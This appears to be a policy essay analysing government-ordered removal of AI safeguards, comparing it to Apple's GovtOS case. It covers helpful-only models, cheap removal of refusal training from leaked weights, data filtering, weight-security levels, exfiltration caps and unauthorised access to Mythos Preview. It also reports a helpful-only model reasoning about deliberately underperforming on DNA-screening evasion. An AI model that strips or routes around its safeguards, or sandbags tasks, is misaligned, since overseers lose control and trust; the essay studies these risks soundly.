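If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the tester has not learned whether it could. Anthropic found that some of its automated tests on known biological weapons underestimated the ordinary model's abilities because it refused, so it ran them on a helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Its specialists also used that version when they probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons, as did the participants in controlled trials. One trial gave the model to five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate, an expert in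 operations and an experienced user of language models.

Some of the testers came from outside the company, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte. Such testers need only a connection to the model, not a copy of its file. Even so, access to a version of Claude with its safeguards removed has extended beyond a few engineers at Anthropic.

Anthropic has also made helpful-only versions of models other than Mythos 5. It tested a helpful-only Opus 5, and then a helpful-only Mythos 5.1, on running online influence campaigns. It also used a helpful-only Opus 4.8 to question the helpful-only Mythos 5 and score its behaviour in about 1,450 investigations. Opus 4.8 was already on sale, so Anthropic evidently does not delete these versions as soon as it finishes testing the models they came from, and instead uses them as tools in later work. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but other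 laboratories that test for dangerous abilities face the same problem with refusals and have the same reason to make helpful-only versions.

Rozenshtein, writing in February, thought the government's 2016 attempt to make Apple write software was the closest analogy to an order that Anthropic retrain Claude. The analogy is weaker if a suitable helpful-only version already exists, because Anthropic would have to hand over a model it had already made for another purpose. It could no longer argue, as Apple did, that the only safe course was never to create what the government wanted.

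The government could argue, as it did about Apple's signing key, that Anthropic already guards a helpful-only model and so can guard this one. Anthropic could reply that its existing model is a testing tool that a limited number of people use for a limited purpose, while a military would use the model every day and in many places. Susan Landau made the same objection about GovtOS, and I think this difference in use matters more than whether the file already exists. Even if the order were for an existing helpful-only model, it would increase a danger that Anthropic has accepted on a smaller scale, because it would add users and probably copies.

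The existing versions would not fit such an order exactly, because the helpful-only model in the June tests came from an earlier stage of training than the released Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the two to have similar dangerous abilities but did not compare them directly. A military customer would presumably want the finished model, so Anthropic might have to repeat the refusal-removing training on it. That would create a new set of weights, though by a method the company had already used several times.

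The removal is also incomplete. Anthropic had another model screen 2,440 test transcripts, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only Mythos 5, for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and researchers then read the nine that stood out. In two, the helpful-only model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks used by companies that make DNA to order, and it wrote in its reasoning that it should not try too hard to evade them. In six more, it wrote about whether to refuse a harmful or dual-use task, then did the task. Anthropic had not intended any of this. These traces probably matter little in practice, but they suggest that a government could not easily confirm that all refusals had been removed from a model it received.

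### Knowledge left out of training

The safeguards described so far restrain a model that already has the relevant ability. A developer can instead try to keep the model from acquiring that ability by leaving certain material out of its training. To undo this safeguard, someone has to teach the model what it missed, rather than remove a refusal or switch off a classifier.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It planned from the start to publish the weights, so it could not rely on classifiers running on its own servers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. During this work, the company noticed the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered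 through the general training data and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

It then measured the result on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code the attacker chooses. A version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version.

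The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test. Without the cuts, the new round of training would have raised that score by about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed fewer than ten of those points, roughly a sixth. Most of the hacking skill survived because a model that gets better at understanding and changing programs also gets better at breaking them. Leaving out data might work better for knowledge that a model cannot pick up indirectly, such as the details of a particular pathogen, but Moonshot's figures cover only hacking, so they don't show whether it would.

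A government might gain little by ordering this safeguard undone. The model already solves four in five tasks on this test, and the order would raise its score by at most about ten percentage points.

A compelled build of this kind would be the closest equivalent to GovtOS, since the developer would have to create weights with an ability that its released model lacks. But such weights may already exist. To measure the effect of its cuts, Moonshot had to train a version without them, which scored 90.5%. If the company kept that version, it could comply with an order by handing it over. Any developer that measures a safeguard this way also produces a model without it. A developer that left the material out from the beginning and never trained a comparison version would have to train the missing ability into a model.

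Moonshot promised to publish the full weights by 4 November. Once they are public, a government that wanted this safeguard gone might not need to compel anybody, because anyone with the file, suitable material and enough hardware can teach the model the missing knowledge through further training. The model has nearly three trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, so the hardware is a serious obstacle for an individual but a much smaller one for a government. A user might also recover some of the missing knowledge without training by putting documents about the flaw into the request, since K3.1 Pro can take in about a million tokens, or word fragments, at once.

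### What each order would add

The table applies to a model that stays on the machines where it already runs. If the order also sent the weights elsewhere, there would be another copy to guard, no matter which safeguards the order removed.

| Demand | New object | Would an order add a new thing to guard? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop contract terms | A permission | No. Officials could abuse it, but a thief could not use it. |
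| Change the standing instructions | A text | Only if the text overcomes trained refusals and works for other users. |
| Switch off external classifiers | An access setting | Yes, the accounts that have it. The weights stay the same. |
| Supply a helpful-only model | A new set of weights, unless a suitable version exists | Yes, if the developer must train one. Otherwise the order adds users and perhaps copies. |
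| Add knowledge that was left out | A new set of weights with a new ability | Yes, unless the developer kept a version trained with the material left in. |

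## What a leaked copy would give its holder

A reusable exploit is a tool that defeats a protection and works again on other targets or for other holders. GovtOS would have been reusable only by someone who also had the target phone and Apple's signature for it.

A stripped build of Claude fits only part of this definition. It defeats only its own safeguards, so having it would not change any other copy of Claude, whereas GovtOS would have acted directly on other people's phones. A leaked model could harm people only through what its holder does with its answers.

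The model, though, is much more reusable than GovtOS. Nobody has to sign it, and it runs on any machines with enough memory and processing power. The holder can copy the file for others and use it for any number of tasks, such as looking for flaws in a bank's software, writing fraudulent emails and answering questions about chemistry.

A capable model can also produce reusable exploits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved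 passwords. GovtOS could not have attacked a device remotely. A leaked model does not unlock anything by itself, but its holder may be able to use it to make tools that do more damage than GovtOS could.

The main practical limit is hardware, since the largest models are too big to run at home. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on tests by Tech Against Terrorism, calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property. But someone with the necessary machines could run a model stripped of its safeguards as an online service, and customers would need only an account.

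Once someone has the machines to run a leaked model, using it costs little. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt at it cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. A thief would pay for machines and electricity instead, so these figures are only a rough guide.

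### What the thief could do with the ordinary weights

Claude's ordinary weights already exist and are worth stealing, whatever a government orders. A thief who has them can modify them until the model stops refusing. If that is easy, a copy with its safeguards already removed only saves the thief some work, and the order that created it adds little danger. This is the counterfactual objection to applying Apple's argument to AI. Under this objection, the harm from the order is the difference between what the same thief could do with the stripped copy and with the ordinary one.

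Recent evidence on cost supports the objection. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5 in April 2026, when it was the strongest downloadable language model. They judged it similar in ability to GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas with both harmless and dangerous uses, and they undid its safeguards with less than $500 of computing. Anyone equipped to run a model of that size has already spent many times that amount on hardware.

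AISI likewise found that people who hold a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have removed the safeguards from large downloadable models within days of release. Its sample of 27 models included two with safeguards deliberately removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Only 57% of responses across the whole sample were full refusals, so the ordinary models were not very secure either.

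The $500 understates the full cost of removing the safeguards because it covered computing but not skilled labor. Kimi K2.5 also refused fewer dangerous requests than its Western rivals to begin with, and its safeguards may have been easier to undo than Claude's would be. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that removing safeguards has uncertain results in the largest models and can make a model perform measurably worse.

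A helpful-only model from the developer would probably have fewer such defects, because the developer has the original training data and can test the result at length. Stealing it would therefore give a competent thief only a modest advantage, a few days saved and some confidence that the model still works properly.

However, the objection assumes that the thief could have stolen the ordinary weights, which will not always be true. Someone with only a stolen login cannot alter the weights, so a stripped build would give them a model without the refusals and any classifiers they would otherwise face. The objection also fails if a government keeps its stripped copy somewhere less secure than where Anthropic keeps the ordinary weights. A thief who could break into only the government's site would have stolen nothing without the order, so all the harm from the leak would be due to the order.

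### Safeguards that survive a theft

The objection is about as strong as it could be for external classifiers, because a thief gets the same model file whether or not an order has switched the classifiers off. AISI notes that monitoring and banning users also work only while the developer controls access.

The ordinary weights do not contain knowledge that the developer left out of training, so a thief would have to find suitable material, train the model on it and test whether the training had worked. O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering a model's early training data produces a safeguard that resists tampering. This is plausible, because retraining can quickly restore an ability that a model has been trained not to use, but has to build a missing one from scratch. A government-ordered model with the missing knowledge added would therefore give a thief something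 they could not easily make from the ordinary weights.

How much a leaked copy would give its holder depends on what the model can look up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a model connected to a search tool can supply harmful information it never learned. But a model that never learned a subject may search it badly, just as human novices search a field less well than experts do. Apparently nobody had tested this directly on large models. O'Brien and colleagues found that some methods of making a model unlearn a subject also stopped it from using harmful material it retrieved, but tampering undid their effects.

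How much a leaked copy helps its holder also depends on what they want to do. An unfiltered copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would add little for a hacker, since Moonshot's filtering removed only a small part of the model's hacking ability. An unfiltered copy of a model could help someone seeking a biological weapon much more.

Researchers are also trying to make trained refusals harder to remove, ideally so that removing them ruins the model. Their progress is hard to judge. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, in which each group tests its defence against different attacks and measures success differently. To allow comparisons, it tested 21 downloadable models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. *Guardrails Under Test* concluded a few months later that no developer of downloadable models had publicly and convincingly solved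 the problem.

For now, then, the objection holds for trained refusals. It will weaken if this research succeeds, because the better the ordinary weights resist tampering, the more a thief gains by stealing a stripped copy instead. A developer whose refusals were very hard to remove would have a much stronger case than Anthropic has today for never producing a model without them.

Some thieves lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but that matters less if the weights are public, because only one person has to do the work. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, stripped versions of downloadable models circulate on the same public sites as the originals. If Claude's ordinary weights appeared online, unskilled users would probably have a stripped version within days. A copy that was already stripped would make more difference if the thief kept the file private or sold it to a gang that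 had servers but no machine-learning expertise.

A thief without the computing power to run the model gains nothing from the removal of its safeguards, because the model needs the same hardware with or without them. That limit also weakens with time. *Open-weight models*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI of its findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI within a year or less.

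### Patching a phone and outrunning a model

Apple can often end the harm from a leaked phone exploit by repairing the flaw, which is possible for most flaws outside the boot ROM. Once a user installs the update, the exploit no longer works on that phone, whoever is using it. This is seldom immediate, and some people never install updates. The Firefox attacks show that an update can also help attackers before it reaches users. That danger may be smaller for iPhones, because Firefox's developers work in public and Apple mostly does not.

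AISI notes that after a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, control who uses it or improve its safeguards. The same is true if the weights leak. A stolen copy will work as well in five years as it does today, but it will lose its advantage over models that anyone can download.

On general ability, that advantage now lasts about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many tests into one score comparable over time. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By 3 December the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

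The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months before. In July 2026, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. AISI compared models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on long simulated attacks, and the downloadable models were further behind on the long attacks.

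Other measures mostly fall within this range. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index of general ability since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, so the private tests may be the better guide. If they are, three months underestimates a thief's lead.

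The lead also depends on when the theft happens. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone who stole an unreleased model would be further ahead, while a military copy that had been in service for six months would have lost its lead in general ability and most of its lead in hacking.

A recent case shows how other developers can catch up with a leading model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders of important software, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards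 in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable downloadable model for cyber work.

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) declared the argument over restricting such models pointless. This was somewhat early, because the American centre CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model for hacking that month, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By August the claim was roughly right about Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in the meantime. The best closed models have so far always had a lead over downloadable ones, though each lead is short.

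A stolen model is just as dangerous after openly available models catch up with it, but the theft no longer makes a difference because other people can download something equally good. Nobody is safer as a result, as phone users are after a patch, because the danger has only become more widespread. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

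Against hacking, defenders have a partial equivalent of the patch. They can use the months of lead to repair the flaws a stolen model would find, which reduces what that model can do, though they may not keep up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a rush of critical vulnerabilities in October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but took the strained response as a sign that the system was working. A few months would help defenders much less against biological weapons, because people can't be updated like software.

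### A worked example

The added harm from a stripped build can be estimated as the chance of a leak, times the harm per month, times the months of lead, minus what the thief could have done with the ordinary weights. None of these quantities is known well. The following assumptions are only for illustration:

- The chance that the copy leaks is 10%, and the thief could have stolen the ordinary weights just as easily.
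- With a fully working stripped model, the holder can do 100 units of harm a month beyond what downloadable models already allow. The unit is arbitrary.
- This extra harm stays constant during the lead and then stops.

Let *p* be the chance of a leak, *H* the harm per month and *L* the lead in months. A thief with the ordinary weights spends *d* months removing the safeguards, and afterwards the model is a fraction *q* as useful as the stripped build. Then:

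Added harm = *p* × *H* × [*L* − *q* × (*L* − *d*)]

The table uses leads of three months (Raschka's figure), six and a half months (the middle of Epoch AI's range for hacking) and nine months (the middle of the range for private tests).

| Removing the safeguards | 3-month lead | 6½-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes three days and does no damage (*d* = 0.1, *q* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
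| Takes a month and costs a fifth of the usefulness (*d* = 1, *q* = 0.8) | 14 | 21 | 26 |
| Cannot be done before the lead ends | 30 | 65 | 90 |

In the top row, the lead makes no difference because a thief with either file has the same model until the lead ends, except that the stripped copy lets them start three days sooner. In the bottom row, the ordinary weights can't substitute for the stripped copy, so all of the harm counts. The evidence on Kimi K2.5 suggests that trained refusals belong near the top, or in the middle if removing them damages the model. Biological knowledge left out of the model could belong near the bottom.

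Now suppose that removing the safeguards is easy, but that the order also sends the model to a less secure site, raising the chance of a leak from 5% to 10%. With a lead of six and a half months, the stripped build causes an expected 65 units of harm. The ordinary weights at the old site would have caused 32, so the order adds 33. Nearly all of that increase comes from the move, since sending the ordinary weights to the new site with every refusal intact would have added 32. Under these assumptions, an official worried about leaks should care much more about where the weights go than about whether the model still refuses requests.

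The assumption of constant harm is certainly too simple. If the thief's advantage shrank steadily to nothing over the lead, the figures in the bottom row would halve, while those in the top row would stay at about 1. The calculation also works better for frequent, moderate harms such as fraud and break-ins than for a single catastrophe. For a biological attack, *H* would have to be the monthly chance of an attack multiplied by the enormous harm it would cause, and no one has a reliable figure for either. A very small difference in that chance might outweigh everything else in the table.

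### Who would gain most

A foreign intelligence service that stole the stripped weights would gain a great deal, but it would gain nearly as much from stealing the ordinary ones. It has the staff to remove the refusals itself and the machines to run the result, and the classifiers would not come with the ordinary weights. Members of the public would also gain nearly as much if the ordinary weights leaked online, provided that somebody skilled stripped them and shared the result.

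The extra danger is much larger when the holder can use a build with its safeguards removed but cannot alter the weights, as with a corrupt official or an intruder with a stolen login, than when the holder can alter them. For a private buyer with servers but little expertise, it is probably in between.

A leaked copy's skill at ordinary writing and programming would give its holder the least, since a downloadable model will do the same work within about three months. Its hacking ability would give more, because downloadable models take longer to catch up and even a one-month lead may be enough for a serious attack. But a thief could probably get most of that ability from the ordinary weights too. The extra danger would be greatest if the copy included restored biological knowledge that is dangerous and missing from the released model, because even a capable thief might be unable to recreate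 it from the ordinary weights and an attacker would need to succeed only once.

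## How a model can get out

The worked example used an assumed chance of a leak. A realistic figure depends on how the leak happens. Someone may copy the weights, use the model without permission where it is stored, or train another model on its answers. A defence against one of these can be useless against another. For example, a limit on outgoing data makes copying the huge weights file very slow, but hardly hinders an official who asks the model something the order does not cover.

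### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for protection against copying comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it would probably stop.

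| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who used them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying; two independent layers of defence |
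| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and much less about the two highest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

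One of the 38 routes is an additional, less secure copy of the same data. An order that sends a model to a government site creates an additional copy, though not necessarily a less secure one. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance of copying the weights from the developer over some period and, independently, a 2% chance of copying them from the government. If both sites hold the same file, the chance that it leaks from at least one of them is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%, so the second copy adds risk even though the government's site is the safer of the two. But if only the government holds the version without safeguards, the chance that this version leaks is 2%.

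The government's site could well be the safer one. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend a system connected to the internet against a determined and capable state. Unlike a company that sells its model to the public, a military can keep its model offline. It also already has networks and staff that meet the rules for Top Secret information, which SL5 also requires. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude Gov runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work inside accredited networks. Those protections don't guarantee security, since American intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches too.

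Claude Gov is also a mild precedent for a stripped build. Anthropic trains it further for national security work, partly so that it refuses fewer requests that may be relevant. Classified networks therefore already hold a version of Claude with some refusals relaxed, with Anthropic's agreement.

### The level that laboratories have reached

The leading companies are probably at about SL3 in 2026, according to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic's description of its defences roughly fits that estimate. The company aims to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes from that aim state programmes that target it, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

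RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so Anthropic aims somewhat lower than SL3 on that point, but it goes higher on others. Its staff can run only pre-approved software on their devices, which Attack Surface AI counts as an SL4 measure. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights, and privileged users have to log in again every hour. The company also limits how fast data can leave sensitive parts of its network, but it applies this limit at the network level. SL4 calls for a limit built into the hardware, which an intruder who controls the software could not lift.

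Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, said that no frontier developer can currently stop states with novel chains of attack or sophisticated insiders, according to a blogger's reading of it, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company expects this to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as companies block easier ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as false accounts.

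The companies' plans for reaching higher security levels are fairly loose. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but AI Lab Watch, a critic of the industry, found no details that would make those plans credible. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the industry, which Zvi welcomed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if its competitors match them.

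SL5 is further away. A task force of security engineers, with members from the laboratories and government, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting because nobody can add these at short notice. Its building rules come from the standard American intelligence agencies use for secure rooms, so a government site might already meet them. The chip requirements are harder to meet because commercial AI processors still lack some of the required protections.

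A developer ordered to remove a model's safeguards today would therefore be protecting that model with defences that the developer does not expect to stop a determined state. Technical defences may also not be the whole answer. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. The top priority reported in their paper, *AI Security Priorities*, was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Several of the authors work for a company that sells security services to laboratories, but that gives them little reason to rank deterrence above technical measures.

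### How long two terabytes take to leave

A large model's size gives it some protection that GovtOS would not have had. Apple's software had to fit into a phone's temporary memory, so a thief could have copied it in moments. Claude's weights take up several terabytes and would take longer to copy.

The time needed to copy a file over a network is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Two terabytes is 16,000 gigabits, so over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second the whole file is gone in 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours. An intruder could do that overnight. A cap on outgoing data changes the picture completely:

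| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | about 4½ hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days, or about 5½ years |
| 100 megabytes a day | 20,000 days, or about 55 years |

These times assume that the thief gets the whole allowance, although legitimate users would need part of it. But a thief could shrink the file before sending it, by storing each number less precisely. Shrinking it to a quarter of its original size would cut the 2,000 days to 500, with some loss in the model's quality.

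A cap on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the intruder, which is why Thiergart and colleagues make it the last line of defence. In their design, the weights sit in an isolated enclave inside a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. The cap only has to delay a theft until downloadable models catch up with the stolen one. They have been catching up with the best closed models within three to nine months, depending on the measure. Making the theft of a two-terabyte model take longer than nine months requires a cap of about 7 gigabytes a day or less. A model with restored biological knowledge would need a tighter cap, because other models might take much longer to catch up with it.

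RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The harm to legitimate use depends on how much the model has to send out, so a little-used government build has a large advantage over a public service.

At about six bytes per English word, a public service with 100 million users who each receive 1,000 words a day would send out roughly 600 gigabytes of text a day. Any cap that allowed this traffic would also let two terabytes of weights out in less than four days. A government build with 2,000 users who each receive 5,000 words a day would send out only about 60 megabytes a day. A cap of 100 megabytes a day would allow this, and copying the weights under it would take about 55 years. The gap would be narrower, but still wide, if the government used the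 model to write large programs or run many automated agents.

The first complaint, that caps don't work, also has some merit. A cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a storage drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes. That is why RAND's highest level also includes inspecting devices and supervising everyone who enters. A cap also can't cover delivery of the model, because to supply a stripped build the developer has to let the entire file out of its protected network, which the cap exists to prevent. Thiergart and colleagues would allow transfers of that size only on encrypted physical media. Each new version for the government would require another such exception, with people to prepare the media, carry it and hold the key.

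### A small file of changes

A developer can store a modified model by keeping the original weights and saving only the changes. Low-rank adaptation, a common technique, makes the file of changes very small. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of numbers. The technique trains two thin tables and adds their product to the original table, instead of adjusting every number in the original separately.

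If the original table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. Two thin tables of 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000 together hold 320,000, or 0.32% as many. At that ratio, a file of changes to every table in a two-terabyte model would be about 6.4 gigabytes. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, that file could leave in a week, while the full model would take five and a half years. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that caps protect only things much larger than what legitimately crosses the boundary, and that anything smaller needs other controls.

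However, the file of changes works only with the particular set of weights it adjusts, so a thief needs those weights too. The thief would have to steal them if the original model is Claude, but not if it is a model that anyone can download.

Someone who already has Claude's ordinary weights would gain little from a file that only removes refusals, but much more from one that restores missing knowledge. A leak of that second file could do serious damage despite its small size, but only if the ordinary weights, a much larger file, had already leaked.

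The method for removing a model's safeguards takes up even less data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) points out that some techniques for improving AI can leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen. The same is presumably true of an unusually good way to remove safeguards. Limits on data would not stop an engineer from remembering it and taking it to another employer.

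### Mythos Preview: access without the file

People can misuse a model without copying it. In the clearest recent case, outsiders seem to have been using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, even though Anthropic shared the model with only about fifty organisations.

Bloomberg published that account on 21 April, based on an unnamed source and documents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg reported that a small group on a private online forum got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, to work out where to find the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*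 (2026) describes this as an educated guess at the model's web address, based on how Anthropic named the addresses of its other models.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos Preview regularly since then but had avoided hacking, and could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. A week later Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, relayed Anthropic's assurance that it had revoked the access and knew of no similar problems. The bulletin put the number of people involved at three, citing press reports.

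In its August risk report, Anthropic described an incident that is probably the same one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, after an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights or customer data.

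The month, the outside vendor and the two weeks all fit Bloomberg's story. But Bloomberg described forum members guessing an address, while Anthropic described contractors exploiting a flaw, and neither account of the August report links the two. Anthropic's report therefore doesn't necessarily confirm everything Bloomberg's source said, such as the claim of access to other unreleased models.

In both versions, people Anthropic had never approved used the model even though its weights stayed where they were. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), was not surprised, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said China must already have got in, but that was a guess. His point about how many people had access is sounder, and it matches Susan Landau's point about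 GovtOS.

#### A switch left in the wrong position

Anthropic's August report also disclosed a larger failure in the same part of its business. The company pays outside workers to rate and correct Claude's answers, and from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological classifiers did not run on any of their exchanges with Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted them, often not very thoroughly. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have been hired to test the model's limits.

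The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so nobody saw a warning. When Anthropic discovered the mistake, it had another Claude model review the saved conversations, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from outside workers whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse.

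The outcome is mildly reassuring, since 50,000 people had a less restricted model and apparently did nothing terrible with it. However, most of them did not know about it, and their conversations were mostly short. The case is much less reassuring about containment, because a setting much like the one an order would create reached people it was never meant for, and nobody noticed for eleven months.

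#### Misuse on a government network

A stranger could not have gotten into the classified clouds that run Claude Gov by guessing. Clearances and closed networks should keep out nearly everyone like the forum group. They do much less to stop an official or contractor who has a valid login and a reason to use the model for something the order does not cover.

Such a person might also be harder to catch. Anthropic learned of the vendor incident only through an outside tip, even though it runs the servers. Anthropic does not monitor Claude Gov, so the government would have to detect misuse itself. People on a secret network are also unlikely to show journalists what they are doing.

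The usual defence is to keep records and look for patterns across many requests, because each step of an attack can seem harmless on its own. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen people use stolen accounts and keys to attack the customers who owned them, and it caught several only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. A department could keep its own records, and someone other than the users' immediate superiors would have to read them.

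#### Models that reached outside systems in tests

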